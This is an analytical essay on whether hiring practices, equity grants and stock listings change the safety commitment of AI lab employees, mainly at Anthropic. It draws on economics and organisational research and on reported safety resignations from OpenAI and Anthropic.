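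Dal Bó and colleagues cite specialists in personnel psychology who think that deliberately distorted answers from applicants may be a smaller problem than people often assume. These specialists still advise employers to ask for truthful answers and to make it possible to check them. In Mexico, applicants signed an honour code and gave contact details for their previous employers. No one can check how a candidate would feel about a crash that has not happened. Anthropic's interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced, and that answer is easier to check because it concerns real events and an interviewer can press for details.

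The stock question could still influence who applies. In Uganda, one line about earnings changed what women thought the job was for. A candidate who mainly wants to get rich might be put off by a company that talks about making its own stock worthless, but only if they believe it might happen. Axios mentions two decisions in which Anthropic put its principles ahead of revenue. It refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it limited access to a powerful model. Neither decision clearly cost it money overall. After the dispute with the military, its Claude app became the most popular in US app stores.

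### What a costly signal would look like

Accepting lower pay is more convincing evidence that an applicant cares about the mission than an interview answer, because it is expensive for anyone who does not care. The pay gap has to be large enough to deter people who care little but small enough that people who care a lot still accept. If a job pays $100,000 a year less than the alternatives, someone who values the mission at $150,000 a year will take it, and someone who values it at $20,000 will not. If the difference is only $10,000, both will take it.

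Equity makes such sacrifices hard to interpret. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in March 2025, giving up $100,000 a year in salary for four years, and received the $1 million grant that was worth $24.4 million at the listing. The $400,000 in lost salary is less than 2% of the grant's value at the listing. The engineer may have joined for the mission, but someone who cared only about money and expected the shares to rise sharply would have made the same choice. To test commitment, a lab would have to offer less in total, including equity, than candidates could earn elsewhere. Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so its candidates cannot show commitment by asking for less.

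Lower pay has drawbacks for the lab as well. In Mexico, 43% of the selected candidates accepted the job at the lower wage and 58% at the higher one. A pay cut is also an uneven test of commitment, since someone with savings can afford it more easily than an equally committed person with debts or children.

Judging candidates by their past sacrifices avoids some of these problems. An interviewer can verify that a candidate left a well-paid job for safety research before the field was lucrative. The Uganda study offers some support for this approach, because women with experience of health volunteering responded differently to the high-pay leaflet, and more socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better.

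But even good measures of character leave a lot unexplained. Ashraf and colleagues looked for the traits that best predicted how many visits a Zambian health worker would make. Their best set explained only 31% of the variation among recruits in the community districts, and less than half of the difference in visits between the two groups.

None of the three experiments tested whether scores from an interview about values predicted what people later did. A lab could run that test by keeping its interviewers' ratings and comparing them, years later, with whether employees made sacrifices such as supporting a delay. The comparison would cover only the candidates the lab hired, so it could not show whether the interviews had led it to reject people who would have made the same sacrifices.

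## Do early and later employees of fast-growing firms differ?

People who join start-ups value pay, autonomy and certain kinds of work differently from people who choose large companies. When a young company changes how it employs people, its longest-serving staff seem the most likely to leave. The main studies of these differences did not measure how much people would sacrifice for a mission, so they give only indirect evidence about safety priorities.

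### Who wants to work at a start-up?

In *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?*, Roach and Sauermann (2022) followed 2,394 people who earned PhDs at 39 American universities and then took industrial research jobs. They asked about career preferences while the respondents were still students, up to three years before their first industry job, so working at a start-up could not have shaped the answers.

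The researchers counted a firm as a start-up if it was no more than five years old and had at most 50 employees. About 12% of the PhDs joined one. This included 27% of the students who hoped to found a company, 24% of those who wanted to join a start-up without founding one, and 7.5% of those who preferred established firms. But so many more students preferred established firms that start-ups employed about as many of them as people who had clearly wanted a start-up.

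Students drawn to start-ups cared less about income than those who preferred established firms, and more about the freedom to choose their own projects. They were also more interested in turning research into products. The survey measured attitudes to risk with a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two groups gave similar answers, although students who liked the gamble were more likely to end up at a start-up.

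PhDs at start-ups initially earned about 17% less than comparable PhDs at established firms. Graduates of the highest-ranked departments gave up the most, about $24,000 a year. Among people who had worked for at least five years, those who had begun at a start-up still earned about 15% less.

Roach and Sauermann found little sign that employees made this sacrifice in the hope of getting rich from shares. Three-quarters of start-up employees received stock options, and those who did earned no less than those who didn't. The researchers also cite a survey in which only 10% of American workers with technical degrees saw start-up equity mainly as pay, while 30% compared it to a lottery ticket. Roach told the Illinois News Bureau that some people "simply don't want to be a small cog in a larger machine".

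Accepting lower pay is credible evidence of what someone values, but here it shows a preference for start-up work rather than concern for the public. A researcher who likes bringing inventions to market might even be less willing than others to delay a product. The study also compares different kinds of firm, so it cannot show whether a company's 20th employee differs from its 2,000th. Roach and Sauermann do warn that a successful start-up may struggle to keep its early staff if growth removes what attracted them.

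### How founding ideas persist

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations take on features of the period in which they begin and keep them long afterwards, an idea now known as imprinting. If he was right, an AI lab that began as a small group worried about AI risk might keep some of that character after most of its staff had changed.

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tested a related idea, that founders' beliefs about employment have lasting effects. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reported its first results, from 100 technology firms around San Francisco Bay. The sample later grew to 173 firms, in fields such as software, semiconductors and biotechnology. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used the 101 firms that supplied figures on staff turnover, the proportion of employees who leave in a year.

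Interviewers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model they had started with, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. The researchers sorted the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work, and found five common combinations.

| Model | What ties staff to the firm | How it chooses them | How it controls work | Share of founders |
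|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with the firm's values | Colleagues and culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional independence | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 6% |

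These shares include founders whose answers differed slightly from one of the models. The other 30% or so fitted none of them.

A lab that recruits people who share its mission looks most like the commitment model. But employees in that model are loyal to the company and their colleagues, and a founder could build a close-knit firm around any product.

The founding models often changed within a few years. In 44% of firms, the chief executive's model matched the founder's on all three points. The figure was 57% where a founder still ran the company and 23% where someone else did. Keeping a founder in charge may therefore help a lab preserve its early character, but does not guarantee it.

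Baron and colleagues summarise earlier work from the project that gives better evidence for imprinting. The founder's original model predicted how much management and administration a firm later had, but the current chief executive's model did not. This also suggests that founders were not simply adjusting their memories to fit how the company had turned out.

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) found that changing a young firm's employment model was more disruptive than replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), a new leader alone did not significantly raise a firm's chance of failing, although its share price grew more slowly for a time.

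### What happened to long-serving staff

Turnover was higher in firms that had changed their founding model. In the simplest analysis by Baron and colleagues, a typical firm that had kept its model lost about 7% of its staff in a year, while one that had changed it on all three points lost about 21%. The article mistakenly gives the increase as only about 4 percentage points. The researchers had analysed the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two predictions instead of squaring each prediction and then subtracting.

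The pattern remained after they accounted for company size, age, growth, industry and changes of CEO. But they could not date the model changes, so some firms may have changed models because people were already leaving. Interviewees often described culture changes as divisive, but none described a change as a response to high turnover.

Leaving the commitment or star model was especially disruptive, while leaving bureaucracy seemed to reduce turnover. Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. For example, the result for moving from the star model to bureaucracy comes from a single company.

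Baron and colleagues considered two explanations for the extra departures. Long-serving employees might leave because the firm no longer offered what they had joined for, or recent recruits might leave because they had expected the old model. The researchers did not know who had left, so they looked at how long the remaining staff had been there. For each of the three points on which a firm had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. Because these figures account for overall turnover, they suggest that the early employees were leaving, though the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

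Modest differences in annual turnover have a large effect over several years. At the sample average of 13% a year, 57% of an original group would remain after four years, compared with only 30% at 26% a year. At Anthropic, growth has changed the makeup of the staff more than turnover has, since most employees at the time of the listing had joined in the previous year and a half.

The Stanford results suggest that an AI lab's early staff might leave if the company began to attract and keep people mainly through money. But the researchers recorded what founders and chief executives thought about employment and did not ask employees about their values. The people who left could have been those most committed to the firm's purpose or those who most disliked paperwork.

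### When does growth dilute a culture?

The organisation researchers Harrison and Carroll, in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, explain a company's culture by who joins, who leaves and how fast it grows, as well as by how it trains people. In the model they first published in 1991, each employee has a score for how fully they share the values that management wants. Three processes change the average:

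1. **Hiring.** Recruits arrive with different scores, depending on who applies and how carefully the company chooses.
2. **Socialisation.** Managers and colleagues influence each employee, whose score moves towards theirs.
3. **Departures.** People with low scores are more likely to leave.

A simplified version shows how the first two interact. Scores run from 0 to 1, and management's own score is 1. Let f be the proportion of staff who joined this year, and s the fraction of the gap between employees and management that socialisation closes in a year. Then:

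new average = (1 − s) × [(1 − f) × old average + f × recruits' average] + s

Suppose a company's employees average 0.9, its management is at 1, and it doubles in size by hiring recruits who average 0.5. The company's average falls to 0.7. If socialisation then closes a fifth of the gap to management, the average recovers to 0.76. If this repeats every year, the average after socialisation keeps falling but eventually settles at 0.67.

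The next table uses invented numbers to show where the average settles under different conditions. Ordinary recruits score 0.5 and well-matched ones 0.9. Weak socialisation closes a fifth of the gap each year, and strong socialisation closes half.

| Staff who joined this year | Ordinary recruits, weak socialisation | Ordinary recruits, strong socialisation | Well-matched recruits, weak socialisation |
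|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Fast growth therefore does little damage if recruits already share the company's values. If they don't, strong socialisation only limits the damage.

Socialisation protects the founding values only if management still holds them. If a lab's leaders became more commercial, socialisation would spread their new priorities instead, and stronger socialisation would spread them faster.

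The result also changes if employees learn mainly from each other. Suppose a company has equal numbers of veterans, whose commitment averages 0.9, and recruits, whose commitment averages 0.5. If everyone has equal influence, both groups move towards 0.7, and the company's average stays there instead of recovering. A research brief from Columbia Business School describes newcomers having a better influence at a company that selected recruits for its values. Once it had hired enough of them, they also improved the performance of existing staff.

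Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, simulated organisations in which people influenced similar colleagues more strongly. The pattern of influence stabilised even as people came and went, and it was more stable when influence depended partly on when people had joined. A small group of early employees could therefore have more influence than its size would imply, as long as newcomers still listen to them.

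Departures can undo some of the dilution. In the hypothetical lab from earlier, 53% of employees were safety-first after the hiring wave. If 10% of them and 30% of the other employees then left, the proportion would rise to 59%. Unvested equity would weaken this effect if it persuaded people who disliked the lab's caution to stay.

### Three reasons early employees might care more

Suppose a lab surveys its staff in 2026 and finds that 80% of those hired in 2022 are safety-first, compared with 50% of new hires. At least three different histories would produce this result, so it doesn't by itself show that the lab used to attract more committed people. In each history, the lab hired 200 people in 2022.

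| Explanation | Safety-first on arrival | What happened next | Safety-first in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort effect: different people joined | 160 of 200 | Nobody left or changed their mind | 160 of 200 |
| Tenure effect: the job changed them | 100 of 200 | Another 60 became safety-first | 160 of 200 |
| Survivor effect: the less committed left | 100 of 200 | 75 of the other 100 left | 100 of 125 |

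Of the three explanations, only the cohort effect would mean that hiring has changed. If it is correct, the 2026 recruits will probably stay at about 50%. If either of the other two is correct, they may reach 80% by 2030 without any change in recruitment.

The effects can also offset each other. The 2022 group might have been 95% safety-first on arrival and become less so as its shares rose in value. The survey would then show early employees as more committed, even though equity had changed them most. The survivor effect can reverse too if a lab abandons the priorities that attracted its early staff, because the most committed of them may leave first, as the Stanford results hint.

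To tell these histories apart, a lab would have to ask employees the same questions when they joined and every year afterwards, and keep the answers of those who left. Comparing the first answers of recruits from different years would reveal any cohort effect. Changes in a person's answers over time would point to a tenure effect, and comparing the first answers of employees who left with those of employees who stayed would reveal any survivor effect. Outside researchers would probably get more honest answers than the lab's managers.

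Even these records could be misleading if something changed everyone's views at once. A serious AI accident in 2025 might make the 2022 recruits more cautious, and the lab could mistake this for an effect of working there. Surveying AI researchers outside the lab in the same years would help to separate the effect of the accident from the effect of working at the lab.

Roach and Sauermann came closest to this design, because they recorded people's preferences before the first job and then observed which job they took. This let them separate the preferences people already had when they joined a start-up from the effect of working there. Researchers could measure the hiring effect directly by repeating the method with students who are considering AI labs and also asking how long a delay they would support.

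## Who stays and who leaves when the shares soar?

A rising share price can keep employees at a lab or help them leave, depending on how much of their equity has vested and whether they can sell it. Studies found that inventors and well-paid staff became more likely to leave after their companies went public. Some researchers have resigned from AI labs over safety, but the available figures do not show whether employees who put safety first leave more often than their colleagues.

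### When equity holds people and when it frees them

Employees who resign usually lose their unvested equity, so a valuable grant can keep them at a lab after they have lost faith in its mission. Vested shares make it easier to leave once the owner can sell them, because the money can replace a salary.

Take an employee who has come to think their lab is reckless. They would give up $500,000 to get out, plus half the value of any shares they could sell. They resign if:

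$500,000 + half of saleable equity > unvested equity

Their grant was worth $400,000 when they joined and vests evenly over four years. The table shows what they would do before and after a tenfold rise in the share price.

| Situation | Vested | Unvested | Would give up to leave | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year in, before the rise | $100,000 | $300,000 | $550,000 | Leaves |
| One year in, after the rise | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million | Stays |
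| Three years in, after the rise | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million | Leaves |
| Three years in, after the rise, but unable to sell | $3 million | $1 million | $500,000 | Stays |

At the higher price, this employee would stay for about two years and four months. The lab could keep them longer with new grants. If it gave them another $2 million in equity after three years, they would have $3 million unvested and would not resign.

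The price rise increases the cost of resigning after one year from $300,000 to $3 million, so only objectors with very strong convictions leave, while mildly disillusioned colleagues stay.

Most of Anthropic's employees are recent recruits, so much of their equity has probably not vested, and the lock-up stops them from selling most of the rest. For now, their shares are more likely to keep them at the company than to enable them to leave. That should change as their grants vest and the lock-up ends.

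### Why companies give equity to everyone

*Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) examines three possible reasons for the practice. Options might make people work harder, attract people who are optimistic about the company, or make leaving expensive. Using a survey from 2000 of companies that offered options to most of their staff, the paper calculates what would have to be true for each reason to justify the grants.

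They rejected the idea that companies grant options to motivate employees to work harder. One large company gave new middle managers options worth about $272,000 each, but each grant covered only about a millionth of the company. For the grant to make sense as an incentive, each manager would have to create an extra $63,500 of value a year through effort that cost them about two cents. The company could surely find a simpler way to reward so little effort.

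The other two reasons fitted the data better. At 205 of the 216 companies analysed, a fairly risk-tolerant employee who expected the shares to rise by 25% a year would prefer the options to cash that cost the company the same. Paying in equity therefore tends to attract people who expect the company to grow quickly.

Options also help to keep staff because companies in the same industry often prosper together, so the options gain value just as competitors raise their offers. At the median company, a middle manager earned $90,000 a year. One who left a year after receiving a grant would forfeit options worth about $71,000 if the industry was thriving, but only about $16,000 if it was struggling. At AI labs, the boom that brings researchers large outside offers also raises the value of their unvested stock.

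These calculations show that retention is a plausible motive, but they do not show how many people stayed because of their options.

### What happens after a company lists

When Google listed in 2004, its prospectus warned that fully vested senior staff "may not have sufficient financial incentives to stay with us". In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) tested whether listing drives away skilled people. Bernstein compared companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew, because companies may choose to list when their research is at its peak, which could make a before-and-after comparison misleading.

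Companies that withdrew might still have been weaker, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, in the two months after each filing. A fall in the index made companies more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of their research. Bernstein found that listing reduced the average number of citations to a company's patents by about 40% over five years, while the number of patents did not change.

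Listing also made inventors about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%, according to an earlier draft by Bernstein. At companies that listed, the inventors who left had previously produced more highly cited patents than those who stayed, while the reverse was true at companies that withdrew their plans to list. Listing therefore seems to have changed which inventors left as well as how many.

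Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied the same method to American census records, which cover all kinds of employees. On average, 2.3% of staff left for key positions at start-ups within three years of a filing. Completing the listing raised this departure rate by more than five percentage points, with larger effects among younger and better-paid employees and in high-tech companies. That increase is more than twice the average rate, so it cannot apply to every company. The method measures the effect only at companies whose listing depended on the market, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

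Early employees may leave because they can afford to, or because the company no longer suits them. Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, considers both explanations consistent with the patent results. An earlier draft by Babina and colleagues likewise suggests that employees may find it easier to accept the risk of joining a start-up once they have new wealth, or may dislike how the culture has changed.

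Some evidence favours the second explanation. Andrews (2013), summarising Bernstein's research, reports that inventors were more likely to leave if the chief executive did not also chair the board, an arrangement that usually gives investors more influence. Wealth alone would not obviously produce that difference. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Cost of Going Public* (2025) also reports that employees become significantly less satisfied after a listing, based on 3.7 million employer reviews on Glassdoor.

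If wealth is the main cause of departures, an AI lab will lose early employees with all sorts of views, whereas a more commercial culture will mainly drive out people who joined for the original mission. The studies included no questions for employees about ethics or safety, and Anthropic listed too recently for any similar effect to show.

### What a lab loses when its objectors leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. One of his examples was Nigeria's state railway, which remained inefficient even though its customers could switch to lorries. The customers who would have complained most were among the first to switch, and public money protected the railway from the loss of their business.

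A lab with plenty of applicants and investors is similarly protected. It can replace a safety researcher who resigns without fixing the problem that made them leave, and it loses someone who would have raised that problem in meetings. Even one departure can change a decision. Suppose five of the nine people reviewing a release want to delay it. If one of the five resigns and their replacement disagrees, five of the nine now favour release, although the proportion of safety-first staff in a lab of 5,300 has fallen by only 0.02 percentage points.

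Employees can gain influence by threatening to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. The threat is more credible from someone whose equity has vested than from someone with millions still to vest. But an employee who carries it out can't use it again and has to argue from outside the company.

### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020, partly because of disagreements with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. Most of the rise in OpenAI's value came later, so the cofounders' equity in OpenAI gave them less reason to stay than a senior researcher's would today. By leaving, they gave up their influence over OpenAI's decisions and gained control of a competing lab. Leaving eventually made them billionaires, though they couldn't have counted on that in 2021.

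A larger group of safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April, estimated that of about 30 people working on the long-term dangers of highly capable AI, only about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

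Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" but could not speak to everyone's reasons. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Some researchers who stayed continued similar work on other teams, so the loss of a safety team did not end all of that team's research.

Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had been there four months, and he told Axios that employees must stay for six before any stock vests. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

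The size of Coxon's grant is not public. If he had received $1 million in share units at the May 2026 valuation, vesting evenly over four years, his first six months' worth would have been about $194,000 at the listing price. He would have lost that amount by leaving in September instead of waiting two more months, and would have forfeited the other seven-eighths of the grant either way.

His decision to give up Anthropic equity is stronger evidence of conviction than an interview answer. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the Anthropic equity easier to give up. Owning OpenAI equity also gives him a financial interest in one of Anthropic's competitors, although his warning covered the whole industry.

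Others have spoken up without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lab whose senior staff can speak this openly keeps some of the criticism it would lose if they left.

### Why public resignations do not show a rate

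Nobody knows how many people leave for the same reasons as Coxon but say nothing. Some may want to protect friendships or future jobs, and departing OpenAI employees once risked losing their vested equity under the company's exit agreements if they refused to promise not to criticise it. News coverage is also a poor guide to how many such departures there are. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, but he was one person at a company of about 5,000.

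Counting safety resignations can also mislead because the number rises as a lab grows, even if employees are no more likely to leave. If 1% of staff resigned over safety every year, a lab of 800 would have 8 such resignations and a lab of 5,300 would have 53. To measure the retention effect, researchers would need to compare the departure rate of safety-first employees with that of their colleagues.

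Kokotajlo's estimate comes closest because it includes the size of the original group, and it implies that nearly half of that group left OpenAI within months. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that 33% of OpenAI's recruits left within two years. The comparison suggests that safety staff were leaving unusually fast in 2024, although Kokotajlo's figure is a former employee's recollection and SignalFire's covers an earlier set of recruits.

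The table compares SignalFire's figures with the data company Zeki's numbers, which Nolan (2026) published in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Lab | Recruits still there after two years | Technical staff hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

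Anthropic does best on both measures, but neither provides much evidence about the effect of its recent wealth. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the 80% figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the figure is probably based on little more than a hundred people. Two or three of them could account for its two-point lead over Google DeepMind.

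Zeki's ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast a lab grows. Nolan reports that Anthropic's technical workforce has grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, 22 hires per departure means that about 7 people leave each year for every 100 employed at the start. If the same 7 left but the lab grew by only 27% a year, as Google DeepMind has, the ratio would be about 5. For OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, the same calculation gives about 21 departures per 100. Anthropic therefore still seems to keep its technical staff better than OpenAI does, but by a factor of about three rather than four.

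Zeki used public information, which misses some people, to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The data do not record why anyone left. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that reasons for moving to rival labs included stock in companies that had not yet gone public, large cash offers, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Equity can therefore draw people away from one lab as well as keep them at another. Of those who left Google DeepMind over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI.

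Departure rates also vary by job. SignalFire (2026) put annual attrition at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales staff and designers at twelve large technology companies. If labs follow the same pattern, departures alone would slowly raise the proportion of engineers. SignalFire did not publish separate figures for safety researchers.

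## Does owning shares change what people believe?

Owning shares can change people's political opinions, even when the shares are worth less than $100. In two field experiments, people received money or shares to invest. Investors in Israel moved to the left on peace, and investors in England moved to the right on economic questions. A third study found that Finnish towns voted further to the right after telephone customers there became shareholders. None of these studies covered AI safety, so they show that equity could change the views of AI lab employees, but not in which direction.

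### Israel: investors and the peace vote

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) tested whether investing changed how Jewish Israelis voted in the March 2015 election. The Israeli left and right disagree mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. Left-wing parties wanted to restart peace negotiations, while right-wing parties thought concessions were too dangerous.

Jha and Shayo randomly assigned 1,345 voters to an investing group of 1,036 or a comparison group of 309, which received nothing to invest (2018, an earlier version of *Valuing Peace*). They offered each investor about $50 or $100 in Israeli shares, Palestinian shares or vouchers for buying shares. For up to seven weeks, investors could trade a tenth of their holdings each week, and anyone who entered no decision lost that tenth.

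People in such a study might say what they think the researchers want to hear, so the researchers asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys. At the end, they asked the 840 people who had accepted the assets what the study could teach researchers. Only one mentioned the election, and seven others mentioned politics.

| Vote in 2015 | Comparison group | Investing group |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 24.8% | 30.9% |
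| Centre, other or none | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Right | 35.8% | 31.2% |

The two groups had voted almost identically in 2013. After adjusting for past votes and personal characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimated that the offer of assets raised the left's vote share by 5.9 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4.4. The estimate for the left is fairly secure, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for the right about 7% of the time. Both estimates include people who turned the assets down. Among those who accepted, the left gained 7.3 points.

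The investors had almost no financial reason to change their votes. Before the election, a 1% rise in the right's predicted vote share went with a 1.59% fall in the price of the Israeli shares, or $1.59 on a $100 holding. One vote among 5.9 million eligible voters could hardly affect the outcome. The researchers also cashed out about a third of the investors just before the election, and these people moved left at least as much as those who still had shares.

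However, in an early summary of the results, *Financial Market Exposure Raises Support for Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2016) reported that among people given Israeli shares, the effect seemed larger for those who still held them on election day. Material interest may therefore have influenced some of them.

Investors also became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem. They were somewhat more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy, but no more likely to expect it to help their own finances. Jha and Shayo conclude that investing made people reconsider the economic risks of the conflict, but they estimate that the more hopeful view of the economy explains only about 16% of the change in votes.

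When the researchers surveyed 943 of the participants a year later, those from the investing group were still 4.9 points more likely to favour a left-wing party.

### England: investors and economic fairness

*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) describes a similar experiment in England that focused on economic views. For six weeks in 2016, participants divided £50 among shares in three companies and could change the split each week. About 60% had never invested in the stock market.

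Two smaller groups helped separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of playing an investment game. One invested pretend money in the same kinds of shares. The other invested real money in assets that followed the ratings of American baseball teams.

The researchers combined answers to four questions about fairness, inequality, luck and merit into one score. The table shows the results from an earlier draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), converted into a percentage of the gap between the average Labour voter and the average Conservative voter.

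| Group | People | Shift to the right, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real money in shares | 1,560 | 12% |
| Pretend money in shares | 311 | 5% |
| Real money in baseball assets | 312 | 4% |

All three shifts are measured against 520 people who invested nothing. Only the first is statistically significant, which suggests that opinions change only when people have real money in real companies, but the results for the two smaller groups are imprecise. A rough calculation from the draft's margins of error suggests that the difference between real and pretend money could easily be due to chance.

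People who invested real money in shares also became about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting workers put some of their National Insurance contributions, which fund state pensions and benefits, into the stock market. Their views on unemployment assistance did not change. According to Margalit and Shayo's summary for VoxEU, the shift in values largely persisted a year later and was larger among Labour voters than Conservatives. There was little sign that the shift depended on whether people had made money.

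The Israeli study, which also included questions about economic policy, only partly replicated the English result. Investors' answers to those questions showed no overall change, although they became more likely to say that people should look after themselves instead of relying on the government.

### Finland: shareholders who never chose to invest

*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) studied a much larger group outside an experiment. People in Finland used to get a landline by buying a certificate in a local telephone company owned by its customers. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 companies of this kind became publicly listed and exchanged the certificates for shares, worth between €262 and €3,088 per certificate. About 120,000 people who had held no listed shares became shareholders without deciding to invest.

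The researchers compared votes in about 2,300 postcode areas before and after the conversions. They estimated that a 10% rise in the share-ownership rate raised the main right-of-centre party's vote share by 1.3% to 3.1%. These are relative changes. If the ownership rate rose from 10% to 11% of residents, the party's vote share would rise from 12.5% to between 12.7% and 12.9%.

The conversions raised ownership by far more than 10%, so their total effect was larger. The draft's most cautious estimate implies a gain of about one percentage point. The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* reports that the right-of-centre vote share rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points after the conversions. This range measures the whole effect of a conversion, so it is not directly comparable with the draft's 1.3% to 3.1%.

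Tax savings are unlikely to explain the shift. Kaustia and colleagues calculated that a one-point cut in the tax rate would have saved a new shareholder about 60 cents a year. In the published version, they also examined conversions that did not lead to a public listing, and the results suggest that neither being wealthier nor being able to sell more easily caused the shift.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. The areas where companies converted were richer and more urban than the rest, and the researchers knew how each area voted but not how each shareholder did. The result held when they accounted for the differences between areas by comparing places where companies converted with others that had similar residents and similar earlier voting trends.

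### Why would such small holdings change opinions?

The studies suggest several explanations, and more than one could be right.

| Explanation | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Material interest | Owners support whatever raises the value of their shares | Weak for small holdings, since Israelis who no longer had shares moved at least as much |
| Attention | Owners follow the markets and give economic effects more weight | Israeli investors read more financial news outlets four months after the election |
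| Learning | Owners come to understand markets and trust them more | English investors became less distrustful, and the Israeli effect seemed larger among people who had not traded recently |
| Identity | Owners start to see themselves as investors and adopt investors' views | None of the three studies tested this directly |

Attention and learning can explain why small stakes were enough. The Israeli investors had to make a decision every week or lose money, and 69% of those who accepted the assets never missed a decision. A $50 holding gave them a reason to check prices and think about why prices moved. Doubling the holding to $100 made no clear difference, although it should have doubled their material interest.

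AI lab employees already know a great deal about their company and its industry, so owning shares may teach them little. But they have far more money at stake than the Israeli participants did. The larger Israeli holding was worth little more than a day's average wage, while the average Anthropic holding is worth 110 years of a $400,000 salary. An employee who helps decide on a release also has more influence over the share price than one voter among millions. Jha and Shayo think larger holdings could give people a direct financial incentive.

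The explanations also differ on what happens after employees sell their shares. Their material interest should weaken, but a change in their beliefs about the world could outlast the sale, as it did in Israel. Equity could therefore still be the original cause even if employees surveyed after a tender offer were no more willing to accept a delay than they were before it.

### Which way would lab employees move?

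Israeli investors seem to have linked the value of their shares to the national economy, and the economy to peace. Owning shares raised support for concessions most among risk-averse people, which suggests that they had come to see the existing policy as more dangerous than concessions. Risk-averse employees at an AI lab might similarly conclude that a hasty release threatened the company, and become more willing to delay it.

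Employees who own shares might equally come to see delay as the main threat. An employee who checks the share price every day often sees it respond to product launches, revenue and competitors' announcements. Serious AI accidents are much rarer, so watching the price is less likely to remind the employee of the damage one would do. This makes a shift away from caution somewhat more likely, at least until an accident happens, but no experiment has tested this.

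*Markets and morality* (Chen and Reinhart, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, those who competed for pay in a tournament became more committed to moral rules. The experiment tested pay, not ownership, but it is another reason not to assume that markets affect everyone's moral commitments in the same way.

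### How people judge evidence in their own favour

Equity could also change beliefs through self-serving bias, in which people interpret evidence in favor of the conclusion that benefits them. The investment studies do not cover this effect.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a series of experiments on whether having a stake in an outcome changes what people believe. Pairs of students read the same evidence from a $100,000 lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist against a driver. One student represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before bargaining, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Students representing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more on average than those representing the driver.

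The bias seemed to arise while the students were reading the evidence. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading it, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterward.

Students who had read about the bias expected their opponents to be biased, but their own predictions were just as biased as those of students who had not read about it. When students had to list the weaknesses of their own case, however, the proportion of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

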